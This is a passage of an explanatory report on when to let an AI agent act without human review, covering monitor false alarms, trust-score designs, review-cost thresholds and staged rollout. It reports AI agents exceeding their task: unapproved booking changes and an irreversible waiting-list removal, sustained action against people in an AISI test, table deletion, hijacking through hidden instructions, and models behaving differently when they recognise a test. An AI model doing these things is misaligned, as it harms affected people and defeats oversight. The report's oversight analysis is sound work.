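The last row uses a false-alarm rate from *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which models were trained to predict from the early steps of a run whether it would fail. With thresholds that caught 95% of the failures, the method raised false alarms on 32% to 53% of the successful runs, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with more than 90% for token entropy. The researchers measured failed runs rather than harmful actions, but a detector with the same rates would flag far more actions than the shop's reviewers could check.

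This problem does not show up in tests with equal numbers of good and bad cases. Liu and colleagues report that 83% of the detector's alerts were correct in such a test, which implies that it flags roughly 17% of normal sequences. If only 10 in 10,000 sequences were faulty, about 0.5% of its alerts would be correct.

A detector can be useful even if most of its alerts are false. Reviewers who checked 508 actions at random would find an average of 0.5 harmful ones, so the detector in the first row makes each review about 16 times as productive. If a review costs $1 and reviewers recognize every harmful action they see, the shop pays about $63 for each one it stops. That is a low price for preventing a stolen account but a high one for preventing a clumsy sentence. This estimate assumes that reviewers examine the 400th false alarm as carefully as the first.

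An alert from a category lookup means that this kind of action has not been checked. If the lookup flags a deletion that turns out to be harmless, the alert is still correct, and reviewing the deletion still adds to the record. The alert counts as false only if the shop treats it as a prediction of harm.

### Whether a warning sign predicts harm

A warning sign can be accurate and still be a poor predictor of whether an action is wrong. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a different warning sign: data having changed since the agent read them. For example, an agent may read that a manager has approved someone's access to a system and plan to grant it. Granting access is wrong if the manager withdraws the approval before the agent acts, but still fine if someone only adds a note to the same file.

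The researchers built 16 operations of this kind in a database and paired harmful changes with harmless ones. They compared guards that check the data at the moment the agent's action takes effect. On the hazards the designers had listed, 45% of actions were unsafe without a guard, and all three guards in the table prevented every unsafe action. The guards differed greatly in how much safe work they blocked.

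| Guard | Blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Anything the system tracks has changed | 100% | 29% |
| Version | The record itself has changed | 80% | 38% |
| Condition | A stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 74% |

The condition guard looks best here, but it protects only against hazards that someone has written down. The researchers also tried five hazards that its conditions did not cover, and it let all five through, including granting access after the approval had expired. The two cruder guards stopped three of the five, including that one, because the record had changed.

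The models' own confidence was again little help in separating safe from unsafe actions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.57, and the models rated most proposed actions near the top of the confidence scale. When the guard used the version number that the agent wrote into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe action, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had read. No decisions led to an unsafe action when the surrounding software recorded the number. For the same reason, a shop's software should look up an action's review history itself instead of asking the agent whether the action is familiar.

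The experimenters chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so the 80% does not estimate how often a version guard would be wrong in a real company. In a separate test, 16 programs changed the data at once. As the experimenters raised the share of harmless changes from 10% to 70%, the version guard's needless blocks rose from 5% to 45% of all attempts.

A lack of past oversight is a similar sign, though the study did not test it. It is easy to look up and covers hazards that nobody has listed, but it will also flag many sound actions. The number depends on how often the agent gets unchecked work wrong, which the lookup can't show.

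If the shop can state what makes an action safe, checking for that directly should cause fewer false alarms. Before a deletion, software can confirm that the request came from the account's owner and that no order is still open. Dubey compared the two approaches on the same runs. Simple programs recalculated each total from the tools' results and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. They caught 96% of the failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the one-class monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in those runs, but in 120 later runs they still caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

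Some requirements are hard to put into such a program. Software can confirm that a supplier's address is correct, but it can't easily tell whether a friendly sentence about next month's stock commits the shop to an order. For an email like that, the best warning available may be that nobody has reviewed a similar one.

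## Turning the record into a permission

Since software can't easily tell whether an email commits the shop to an order, someone has to decide whether a person should read each supplier email before it goes out. The decision depends on how often the agent is wrong, how often a reviewer would notice, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much work a review takes.

### When a review pays for itself

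Let p be the agent's failure rate in a category, c the reviewer's catch rate, L the loss from a failure and R the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss per action is pL. With a review, the shop pays R and still suffers the failures that the reviewer misses, which cost p(1 − c)L on average. The review is worthwhile if

R + p(1 − c)L < pL

which simplifies to

p × c × L > R

The shop should therefore review an action when the failure rate is above R/(cL). *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same threshold for a reviewer who never makes mistakes, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the errors that remain after review.

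Suppose a review costs the shop $2 and reviewers catch 80% of faults. If a wrong refund costs $100, the threshold is 2.5%. The agent's 150 clean refund reviews just meet it, because at that catch rate they put an upper bound of 2.5% on its rate of wrong refunds. If wrongly deleting an account costs $5,000, the threshold is 0.05%, and the shop would need about 7,500 clean reviews.

There is a shortcut for these numbers. By the rule of three, n clean reviews give an upper bound of about 3/(nc). Setting that equal to R/(cL) gives

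n = 3L/R

The catch rate cancels out because reviewers who miss more faults provide weaker evidence but also prevent less harm. Under the formula, collecting enough clean reviews costs three times as much as a single failure, or $300 for the refunds and $15,000 for the deletions.

The 150 reviews support refunds of up to $100 only if all refunds belong in one category. None of them covered a refund above $50. If a wrong refund costs the shop the amount refunded, the three bands look like this:

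| Refund amount | Clean reviews needed | Clean reviews so far |
|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | 30 | 138 |
| $20 to $50 | 75 | 12 |
| Over $50, up to $100 | 150 | 0 |

By this standard, the agent can issue refunds under $20 without approval, and a person should approve the rest. The agent issued only 20 refunds above $50 in three months, so it would take almost two years to collect 150 of them for review.

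The rule leaves out some costs. If holding a refund for approval costs the shop another $2 in delay, R is $4 and the threshold for a $100 loss doubles to 5%. Reviewers may also block correct actions. These costs favor less review, but mistakes can spread when later actions build on unchecked ones, which favors more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a simple model in which the best policy is to review everything or nothing if mistakes don't spread, but can be to review only some actions if they do. In one example, the shop should review about a fifth of the actions even though the expected harm of an unreviewed action is only about a third of the cost of a review. These figures illustrate the model and don't come from real agents.

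Reviewers may also have less time than the rule requires. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that they should then prioritize the cases where a review would do the most good for the time it takes, which may not be the riskiest ones. A reviewer who doesn't know what the shop has agreed with a supplier can do little to improve even a very risky email.

### Rare and costly mistakes

If the agent deletes twelve accounts every three months, collecting 7,500 reviews would take about 156 years. The model, the shop's software and probably the shop itself would change long before then. So no realistic record can justify letting the agent delete accounts on its own when a mistake costs $5,000.

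Rare actions are cheap to review, and the shop could check all 48 deletions in a year for $96. But reviewers would still miss a fifth of the faults. If the agent got 1.2% of deletions wrong, the same rate as for draft replies, the missed faults would cost an average of $576 a year, six times as much as the reviews.

Making deletions reversible would help far more. Suppose the shop kept deleted accounts for 30 days, so that a wrong deletion cost only $50 to put right. These are the expected yearly costs at a failure rate of 1.2%:

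| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion ($5,000 per fault) | $2,880 | $672 |
| Recoverable deletion ($50 per fault) | $29 | $102 |

Once accounts are recoverable, reviewing each deletion costs more than it saves. The benefit doesn't depend on the 1.2% being accurate. If the agent got every deletion wrong, a year's mistakes would cost $2,400 instead of $240,000. This assumes someone notices each mistake within 30 days.

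If the shop can't make an action reversible, it can set a fixed limit that applies however good the agent's record is, such as a ban on deleting accounts with open orders. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly lets agents earn standing permissions for routine tasks that are low-stakes and reversible, for example through a good reputation score, but requires permissions in high-stakes areas to adapt to the risk.

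A fixed limit is also useful because expected cost is the same for one $5,000 loss as for fifty $100 losses. A small shop that could survive the smaller losses over a year might not survive the large one. And an agent's good record is little protection against a stranger who tricks it into deleting someone else's account, if nobody tried that during the reviewed period.

### The average or the upper bound

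The refund calculations used the upper bound on the failure rate, while the table of deletion costs used an average. If the tally starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate as equally likely, the average falls below the threshold after about L/R clean reviews, a third as many as the upper bound requires. Using the average, the shop needs about 50 clean reviews for a $100 loss and 2,500 for a $5,000 one.

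In many cases, the upper bound and the average lead to the same decision. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) proves that an error in an estimated probability causes no loss unless a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the true value. After 150 clean reviews, the agent's failure rate has an upper bound of 2.5% and an average of 0.8%. With either figure, the shop does better to let the agent act alone if a failure costs less than $100, and to review the action if a failure costs more than about $300. The shop has to choose between the two figures only when the cost of a failure falls within that range.

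The argument for using the average is that it gives the lowest expected cost. When an action could lose $200, a review costs $2 and prevents an average of $1.31 in losses, so a shop that relies on the upper bound loses an average of 69 cents on each action it reviews.

But the average depends on the starting tally, especially when there are few reviews. If the shop starts from the draft replies' fault rate of 1.2%, the average is below the 2.5% threshold before anyone has reviewed a refund, so the agent could issue $100 refunds alone from the first day. If refunds turned out to be harder than draft replies, the shop might not find out, because it would have stopped reviewing them. A shop that is too cautious keeps collecting reviews, so it will eventually learn that it can let the agent do more alone.

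This difference is a good reason to use the upper bound when deciding whether to allow autonomy in an unchecked category. The average makes more sense when waiting has serious downsides or when the category closely resembles one with a long record.

### How published designs do it

Most published designs give the agent a score or a level of permission and raise it as the agent's record improves, rather than starting from how bad a mistake would be. The six designs below differ widely, and none comes with results from live use that would justify its thresholds.

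AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* is a vendor's blog post describing a pattern for customers to build with AWS products. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a standard, but it is an internet-draft, a working document that has a single author and expires in March 2027. *The Digital Apprentice* is a preprint in which Weber and Taneja (2026) present their company's framework. Their small pilot measured output quality and did not test the promotion rules.

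*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) describes a framework that scores the risk of each action and stores the result. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), a workshop paper, presents a permission system and tests it against attacks in two benchmarks. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy called TRAP in a simulation with made-up signals and no real agent.

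| Design | Starting trust | Record kept for | Minimum evidence to gain freedom | Who approves | How the agent loses freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Lowest of four tiers | Each agent | A high score throughout a 50-action window | The score decides | At once, if the score or safety falls too low |
| Sato | 0.5 out of 1 on five scales | Each agent | 20 sessions | A person | A person decides, except for mild warnings |
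| Weber and Taneja | Observation only | Each skill | A low and falling correction rate | A person | Automatically, if corrections or unfamiliar cases increase too much |
| Satta Chiris and Mishra | No trust score | Each action and its context | No fixed number | A risk score or a person | An operator edits the stored entry |
| Suresh and Gao | 0.8 out of 1 | Each agent | None, if the permission requires 0.8 or less | Written rules decide | Trust falls by 30% after each anomaly |
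| Shihab and colleagues | Set by the first readiness score | Each agent | Three high scores in a row | The score decides | At once, but only after a sharp drop |

A starting value means little until we know what it permits. In AWS's pattern, a new agent can only read and list data, even if it did well in tests. Sato's 0.5 is a neutral baseline, and the draft doesn't allow a recommendation to raise an agent's authority until the agent has completed 20 sessions. Suresh and Gao's 0.8 is exactly the trust their example policy requires for sending money, so a new agent can send money at once if it passes the other checks, which include having looked up the balance first. That makes sense for a system that mainly guards against hijacked agents, since a new agent is no more likely to be hijacked than an old one, but the starting value isn't evidence that the agent will send the right amount.

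The minimum amounts of evidence are also small. Even with perfect reviewers, 50 actions without a fault give an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, and 20 sessions without one give 14%. At $2 per review, 50 clean actions would justify letting the shop's agent act alone only if a mistake cost less than about $33. AWS's pattern does have other safeguards. The agent has to pass a set of tests before each release, and a single unauthorized tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release. The system also mixes test cases with known answers into the agent's live work.

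Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate may come from a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully, and recommend planting occasional test cases. But their promotion rule is flawed because it requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three review periods earlier. An agent that has never been corrected can't meet that condition, because its rate can't fall below zero, so the shop's agent would fail it even with 150 clean refunds.

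AURA treats the absence of a similar past action as one reason to ask a person, but it also allows a language model to score an unfamiliar action by itself. In the sample settings, the system automatically approves actions with a risk score below 30 out of 100. It then stores the score and can reuse it when the action comes up again, so the second supplier email would have a precedent even if no person had read the first.

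Sato's draft could also discourage agents from asking for help with something new. A request that a person approves within 30 seconds counts as trivial and slightly lowers the agent's judgment score. But in an unchecked category, a quick approval may be the evidence the shop needs.

### How quickly an agent loses its freedom

Several of these designs make it harder to gain permissions than to lose them. TRAP, for example, combines trust, stability and risk into a readiness score between 0 and 1. The agent moves up one level after three high scores in a row, and moves down at once if the score drops by more than 0.10 in a single step. Shihab and colleagues found that the details of these designs matter.

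A test on 100 simulated runs compared TRAP with a symmetric policy, which requires three scores in a row before either raising or lowering the agent's authority. In each run, the agent's condition worsened for 20 steps. When the decline was sudden, TRAP left the agent with more authority than its score justified for an average of 0.8 steps, compared with 9.8 for the symmetric policy. When the same decline took 5 to 20 steps, TRAP did worse, leaving the agent with too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 steps, while the symmetric policy stayed at about 10.

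This happens because only a sharp drop can lower the agent's level. A score could fall by 0.09 five times in a row, losing 0.45 in total, without affecting the agent's permissions. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second rule based on how low the score is, but did not test one. A shop that watched only for sudden jumps in its refund error rate could likewise miss a slow rise from 1% to 5%.

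Under Sato's rules for reducing authority, an operator can let the system act automatically on the mildest warnings, but a person must approve any reduction the system marks as more urgent. An agent with a serious problem could therefore keep its permissions until someone approves the reduction, unless another part of the system stops it.

### One score for the whole agent

Four of the six designs keep a single record for each agent. An agent can therefore use good work in one category to gain permission in another where nobody has checked its work, as happened in the early version of Schachter's system. AWS's pattern makes this almost unavoidable at the first promotion. An agent in the lowest tier can only read and list data, so its record contains no writes. If its score is high enough, it moves to a tier where it can write and a person approves only high-risk actions.

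The same problem affects how agents regain trust. In Suresh and Gao's system, a single anomaly reduces a new agent's trust from 0.8 to 0.56, too low to send money. Each normal action then closes 1% of the gap to full trust, so the agent needs 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8, all of which could be balance checks.

Averaging can also hide a failure that reviewers did find. AWS's score gives safety a weight of 20%, with the rest divided among accuracy, consistency, compliance and efficiency. An agent with zero for safety and perfect scores on everything else would score 80 out of 100, enough for the second-highest tier. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety, which applies however high the agent's other scores are.

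That minimum doesn't solve the problem across categories. Suppose the agent's last 50 actions were 48 safe refunds and two disastrous deletions. If each action counted equally, its safety score would be 96, even though it got every deletion wrong. AWS also lowers the safety score when people reject the agent's proposals, but rejecting both deletions would only cap the score at 96.

Risk scores have the same weakness. In AURA, if five kinds of risk were weighted equally, an action that scored 0.1 on four of them and the maximum of 1 on the fifth would get 28 out of 100, low enough for automatic approval in the sample settings. Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate how unevenly the risk is spread, and suggest a targeted review when one or two risks stand out.

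*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) advises against a single trust score. In its example, a trading agent has earned permission to trade small amounts of a few easily sold investments, but it still can't borrow to trade, transfer funds or change the broker's settings. Sato also recommends separate records for each type of work an agent does, and forbids changing an agent's authority automatically based on the combined score alone.

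An agent-wide signal is more useful for taking permissions away. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for running computer networks, too many failures in one category of incident reduce the agent's freedom only in that category, so an unrelated problem doesn't stop good work. But if the shop finds that someone has hijacked its agent, it should suspend every permission at once, because the hijacker could use any of them. The shop can therefore require evidence from each category before granting permission there, and still withdraw every permission after a sufficiently serious fault anywhere.

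### Between full freedom and refusal

If a category's record is too short to let the agent act alone, the shop has several choices besides refusing.

| Option | Example at the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | The agent lists what a deletion would erase, and a person confirms it | People may approve without reading |
| Delay | A deletion takes effect after seven days, and the customer can cancel it | Some requests can't wait |
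| Spending cap | The agent can refund up to $200 a day alone | It limits only financial losses |
| Sandbox | The agent's supplier emails go to a test inbox | No real supplier answers |
| Review afterwards | A reviewer checks yesterday's store credits | Some mistakes are permanent by then |

A good preview makes reviews faster. If a list of open orders and unused credit cut the cost of checking an action from $2 to 50 cents, the threshold for a $100 loss would fall from 2.5% to about 0.6%, so more actions would be worth reviewing.

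Reviewing afterwards spares customers the wait, but it prevents only the part of the loss that the shop can still undo. If u is that part, the rule becomes

p × c × u × L > R

Suppose a wrong $50 store credit is 90% recoverable the next day and a wrong $50 bank transfer is 10% recoverable. Reviewing the credits afterwards is worthwhile if more than about 6% are wrong, which is close to the 5% threshold for reviewing them beforehand. Reviewing the transfers afterwards is worthwhile only if more than 50% are wrong. A late review adds to the record even when it can't recover any money.

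A spending cap works even if the shop knows nothing about the agent's failure rate. With a $200 daily cap, a hijacked agent can't refund more than $200 a day without approval. The cap has to cover all refunds together, because an agent limited to $50 per refund could still issue hundreds of them. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization and identified how to limit the combined effect of many actions as one of the main unsolved problems.

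Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, describes a system that prices each risky action using a cautious estimate of the loss it could cause, then deducts that price from a budget. If the remaining budget is less than the price, the system does something safer instead, such as showing what a database edit would change, logging a proposed deletion without carrying it out, or drafting a large refund for a person to approve. The agent can't get around the limit by splitting a refund into five smaller ones, because all five draw on the same budget.

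Chen tested this in a simulation of five customer-service cases, which counted the cost of wrongly refusing customers as well as wrongly paying them. Without limits, the average loss was $302. A fixed cap on each action allowed 75% of the actions the agent tried to take, weighted by importance, and reduced the loss only to $287. A shared budget of 700 units allowed 77% and reduced the loss to $147. Five scripted cases are weak evidence about real shops, but they illustrate how two policies can allow about the same amount of work and prevent very different amounts of harm.

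A second test shows why a budget can't replace a fixed limit on severe actions. Chen recorded what three AI models tried to do to a database and replayed it 360 times under different budgets. With budgets up to 6,250 units, the system carried out no destructive actions, and the average loss was at most $227. At 6,500 units, the budget was large enough to cover deleting a table, and nothing else stopped the agent from doing so. The system carried out a destructive action in 53% of those runs, and the average loss rose to $947.

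Permissions can also be narrow in other ways. In Suresh and Gao's example, permission to send money covers one call and expires after 30 seconds, and the recipient must come from a trusted source, such as the user's own request. They tested the whole system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent. With GPT-5.4, the system reduced the share of successful attacks from 33% to zero. The agent completed 75% of its tasks under attack, about 1 percentage point fewer than without the system. When there was no attack, the system reduced task completion by 7 points. The tests don't separate the effects of the trust score and the other checks, but the limits on the recipient and the number of calls apply however good the agent's record is.

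For supplier emails, the shop could let the agent write drafts and have a person send them. It could also let the agent send a few fixed messages alone, such as a request for a delivery date, without being able to add a quantity or a price. The agent would save some work immediately, and every draft a person read would count as a review.

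## Building a record through staged deployment

If the shop never lets its agent write to suppliers, there will be no supplier emails to review, and the lack of a record will remain a reason to refuse. The shop also can't find out whether it was too cautious, because the record would be just as empty for an agent that would have written perfect emails as for one that would have ordered a thousand coats by mistake.

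Published research shows a similar pattern. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. The evidence is comparatively strong for agents that read data and diagnose problems, but there is much less for agents that change settings or keep making changes on their own. Operators have good reason not to let agents make such changes before someone has tested them, but this also means that few people see how agents handle them.

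This objection is strong against refusing an action outright but much weaker against caution in general, because an agent can produce evidence without acting alone. The shop can start with simulated emails, then move to real drafts that nobody sends, and then send the drafts that a person approves. After that, it can let the agent send emails alone while a reviewer reads a sample, and finally let it write about more topics and to more people.

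### What each stage can show

In a simulated environment, the agent writes to invented suppliers, whose replies come from a script or another AI model. A few hundred emails take hours instead of weeks, and the shop can test situations without waiting for them to happen, such as a supplier falsely insisting that the shop agreed to a price last month. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations to repeat such tests many times, check the agent's whole workflow and make the tools behave as they would in real use. It also advises them to weigh this realism against the risk of giving an agent real tools too early.

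Simulated tests can't show how real suppliers write, or whether the agent would treat them the way it treats simulated ones. The agent can move on from simulation when it has handled every dangerous situation on the shop's list without a serious fault. It should return for new tests whenever real work reveals a kind of fault that the simulation missed.

Next, an employee writes to suppliers as usual while the agent drafts its own version of each email from the same information. Engineers call this shadow mode. The requests are now real, and a reviewer can compare what the agent would have written with what the employee sent. A difference doesn't always mean the agent was wrong, since the employee may have made the mistake.

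Shadow mode is less informative about long conversations. The supplier replies to the employee's emails, not the agent's drafts, so by the third message the agent is continuing an exchange that a person has kept on track. If the agent's own first email would have confused the supplier, nobody finds out. An agent with a few minor faults can still move to the next stage, because a person will read every email before it goes out, but an agent with a serious fault goes back to simulation.

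Once the shop starts sending approved drafts, suppliers respond to the agent's own words. The reviewer's corrections show how often the agent is wrong, but not what harm its mistakes would have done, because the reviewer fixes the ones they notice before a supplier sees them. A hurried approval also looks the same in the log as a careful one, so the shop should keep adding drafts with known faults to test whether the reviewer catches them. The agent can act alone after this stage, so the condition for moving on should be the strictest. After a serious fault, the shop goes back to unsent drafts until someone has found the cause.

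When the agent sends emails without approval and a reviewer reads a random sample afterwards, the shop learns what happens to the faults that get through and whether the agent's work stays good when nobody has to approve it. Sampling may miss rare faults, and it takes longer than checking every email to show that the agent has got worse. The shop therefore has to be able to restore approval quickly, and the reviewer should be able to order this without a meeting.

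Wider autonomy might mean letting the agent deal with new suppliers, place small orders or negotiate prices. Each of these can be an unchecked category, even if the agent has already sent hundreds of questions about deliveries. The earlier record may justify skipping the simulated tests, but someone should approve the first orders. People should also keep reviewing a random sample of all the agent's emails for as long as it sends them.

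Moving back a stage is easier if everyone knows what would allow a return. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during the tests, and a review of how it designs them. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that these changes were in place and that most testing could resume.

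### A plan for supplier emails

Suppose the shop sends 20 emails a week to suppliers. A faulty email might cost $50 on average, but some could place unwanted orders, so the owner plans for a loss of $100. If a review costs $2, then by the formula n = 3L/R, the owner needs 150 clean reviews before letting the agent send emails alone. At 20 a week, that takes seven and a half weeks.

| Stage | Evidence | Time | Move on after | Move back after |
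|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated emails | 200 emails | 1 week | No serious faults | Does not apply |
| Unsent drafts | 60 drafts | 3 weeks | No serious faults, at most two minor ones | A serious fault |
| Sent after approval | 150 emails | 7.5 weeks | No faults | A serious fault |
| Sent alone, one in four reviewed | 65 reviews | 13 weeks | No serious faults, at most one minor one | A serious fault, or two faults in 20 reviews |
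| Wider autonomy, one in ten reviewed | 2 reviews a week | Indefinite | Does not apply | A serious fault, or two faults in 20 reviews |

The agent would be sending emails on its own after about three months. The owner could save three weeks by counting the 60 unsent drafts towards the 150, since a reviewer judges the same kind of text in both stages. That seems reasonable for first emails but not for replies, because the agent has to deal with the results of its earlier emails only in the approval stage.

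Approving every email is also the fastest way to build the record. If the shop let the agent send emails alone from the start and reviewed one in four, it would need 30 weeks to collect 150 reviews. By then, the agent would have sent 450 emails that nobody at the shop had read.

For some shops, the stages would take too long to be worth completing. A shop that writes to suppliers only twice a week would need almost a year and a half to collect 150 reviews. It might do better to keep approving every email, at a cost of $4 a week. The lock-out objection still partly applies, since the agent may never get to act alone even if it could be trusted to. But the shop loses little, because the agent still writes the emails.

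A strict condition can also keep good agents from acting alone. An agent that gets 0.5% of emails wrong causes an average loss of 50 cents per email, much less than the $2 cost of a review, so it should be acting alone. But it has only a 47% chance of getting through 150 reviews without an error.

After one minor fault, the shop can extend the approval stage instead of starting again. With one fault in n reviews, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, so 237 reviews with one fault give roughly the same bound as 150 with none. The extended stage lasts about 12 weeks. If the shop accepts either no faults in 150 reviews or one in 237, the good agent's chance of passing rises from 47% to 70%. For an agent that gets 2% of emails wrong, the most the shop would accept if its reviewers were perfect, the chance rises from 5% to 7% because the agent gets a second opportunity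 to pass.

The condition for moving back involves a similar choice. Suppose that the agent is sending emails alone, reviewers read five a week and notice every fault, and a change in the suppliers' order forms raises the fault rate from 1% to 10%. These are the chances that four weeks of reviews would send the agent back to approval:

| Move back after | Fault rate still 1% | Fault rate now 10% |
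|---|---|---|
| One fault in 20 reviews | 18% | 88% |
| Two faults in 20 reviews | 2% | 61% |

In those four weeks, the agent would send 80 emails, about eight of them faulty. The faulty emails would cost $800 at $100 each, while reading the 60 emails outside the sample would cost only $120. So if the shop knows that something has changed, it should go back to reading every email for a while instead of waiting for faults to appear in the sample. The two-fault rule makes sense for minor faults when nothing seems to have changed, but one serious fault should trigger the same response at any time.

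### What governments recommend

Official guidance also favours starting small. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. The guidance, announced on April 30 (NSA, 2026), recommends increasing agents' access and autonomy in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's scope. It doesn't specify how much evidence an expansion requires.

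One of their scenarios resembles the shop's situation. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and communicate with vendors, gives it broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and evaluates these permissions only at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and, through the agent, changes contracts and approves payments. A record of well-written emails would not have prevented this, so at every stage of the plan the shop should keep the agent's email tool separate from anything that can sign a contract or move money.

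IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's guidance from January 2026, suggests limiting a rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach, for example by starting with trained users or low-risk internal systems. It also recommends that people approve significant actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data.

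If the shop applied that advice to every email, the agent would never get past the approval stage. That would be sensible for an email that places a large order, but excessive for one that asks when a parcel will arrive. Neither email can be unsent, but a badly worded question about a parcel would do the shop very little harm.

Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes one of the case studies IMDA added in May 2026, which concerns GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services. When GovTech introduced coding agents, it first allowed only its own employees to use them, only on low-risk systems and without outside tools. It used this period to set up central logging and monitoring, test its defences against attacks, and make the work of approving actions easier. A first stage can improve oversight as well as test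 the agent.

Starting with low-risk tasks builds a record only in those tasks. If the agent answered parcel questions without error for a year, its handling of supplier orders would still be almost as unchecked as before. The shop therefore needs to go through the stages within each category, as well as starting with the categories where mistakes do the least harm.

A task can also be riskier than it looks. ASD's ACSC (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that was supposed to reserve gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. Most people would have considered booking a gym class low-risk, which is a reason to require human approval for at least the first few actions even in categories that seem harmless.

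### Hospital privileges and software releases

Hospitals have a similar problem when a clinician wants to perform an unfamiliar procedure. American hospitals grant each clinician specific privileges, so a surgeon with an excellent record in gallbladder operations needs separate privileges to perform a different kind of surgery. The Joint Commission, which accredits many of these hospitals, requires a period of focused evaluation for each new privilege, even for experienced clinicians. A colleague may watch the operations, or reviewers may study the patients' records afterwards.

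This supports the idea that a good record in one category shouldn't automatically bring permission in another. But the supervised cases can be too few to prove much on their own. If a hospital required a surgeon to perform five supervised operations and all five went well, the 95% upper bound on the surgeon's failure rate would still be 45%. The hospital can accept so few because it also knows about the surgeon's training, examinations and similar operations, and has long experience of how surgical skills carry over from one operation to another. The shop knows much less about how an agent's skills carry over, so it needs more direct evidence.

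Software companies often start with a canary release, in which they give a new version of a program to a small share of users and compare its error rate with the old version's. If the new version does no worse, they extend it to more users; otherwise they restore the old one. Bilal and colleagues apply this to agents that repair online services. In their example, an agent investigates why a service has slowed down and proposes a remedy, which then has to pass policy checks and a canary release with set conditions for undoing the remedy.

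Canary releases work best at high volume. If a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, engineers see 10,000 results a day. A rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.3% would mean about 30 errors instead of 10. But 1% of the shop's supplier emails would be only one email every five weeks. Computers also count failed requests automatically, but the shop may not notice an unwanted order until the coats arrive.

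The shop can still limit the damage, as a canary release does, by letting the agent write to only two or three suppliers at first. But someone has to read the emails to judge them, much as a colleague has to watch a surgeon operate. Unlike a supervising surgeon, who can step in halfway through an operation, the shop's supervisor can't intervene once an email has been sent, so they have to check it beforehand.

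### How far test results count in deployment

The plan uses the 200 simulated emails only to decide whether the agent may start drafting real ones, and doesn't count them towards the 150 reviews. This may seem wasteful, since the simulated emails make up almost half of everything reviewers have checked by the time the agent sends emails alone.

Safety engineers have long argued about evidence of this kind. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and the conditions of use are identical. By that rule, simulated emails would not count as evidence, and neither would real ones after a small change to the agent's instructions. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) finds it reasonable to object that this rule is too strict. A small change can make a system far less reliable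 but rarely does, so the old evidence is still relevant, though somewhat less so.

They propose stating how confident the assessor is that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Suppose that, after the simulated tests, the owner is 95% confident that the agent gets less than 1.5% of simulated emails wrong. She is also 90% confident that it does no worse with real ones. The chance that she is wrong about either is at most 15%, the sum of her 5% and 10% doubts, so she can be at least 85% confident that the agent gets less than 1.5% of real emails wrong. Testing more simulated emails would reduce only the 5% doubt, so this argument could never guarantee more than 90% confidence.

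One way to reduce the second doubt is to make the tests harder than real work. If qᵢ is the fault rate for emails of type i and tᵢ is the share of emails of that type, the overall fault rate is

Σ tᵢqᵢ

The tests overstate the real fault rate if they contain a larger share of the difficult types and the agent does equally well on each type in both settings. This example has two types:

| Type of email | Fault rate | Share in tests | Share in real work |
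|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 0.5% | 50% | 90% |
| Dispute about price or quantity | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| All emails | | 5.25% faulty | 1.45% faulty |

The tests would still overstate the agent's overall fault rate if real disputes were somewhat harder than simulated ones. If its fault rate on routine questions stayed the same, the agent would have to get more than 48% of real disputes wrong before it did worse overall in real work than in the tests. Salako and colleagues point out that such arguments still leave some doubt, since the designers may have misjudged which cases are difficult or made a mistake generating the tests.

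Another reason for doubt with language models is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently, so its fault rate on the same type of email could differ between the test and real use. It might be more careful than usual in the test, which would make its results look too good, or less careful if it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

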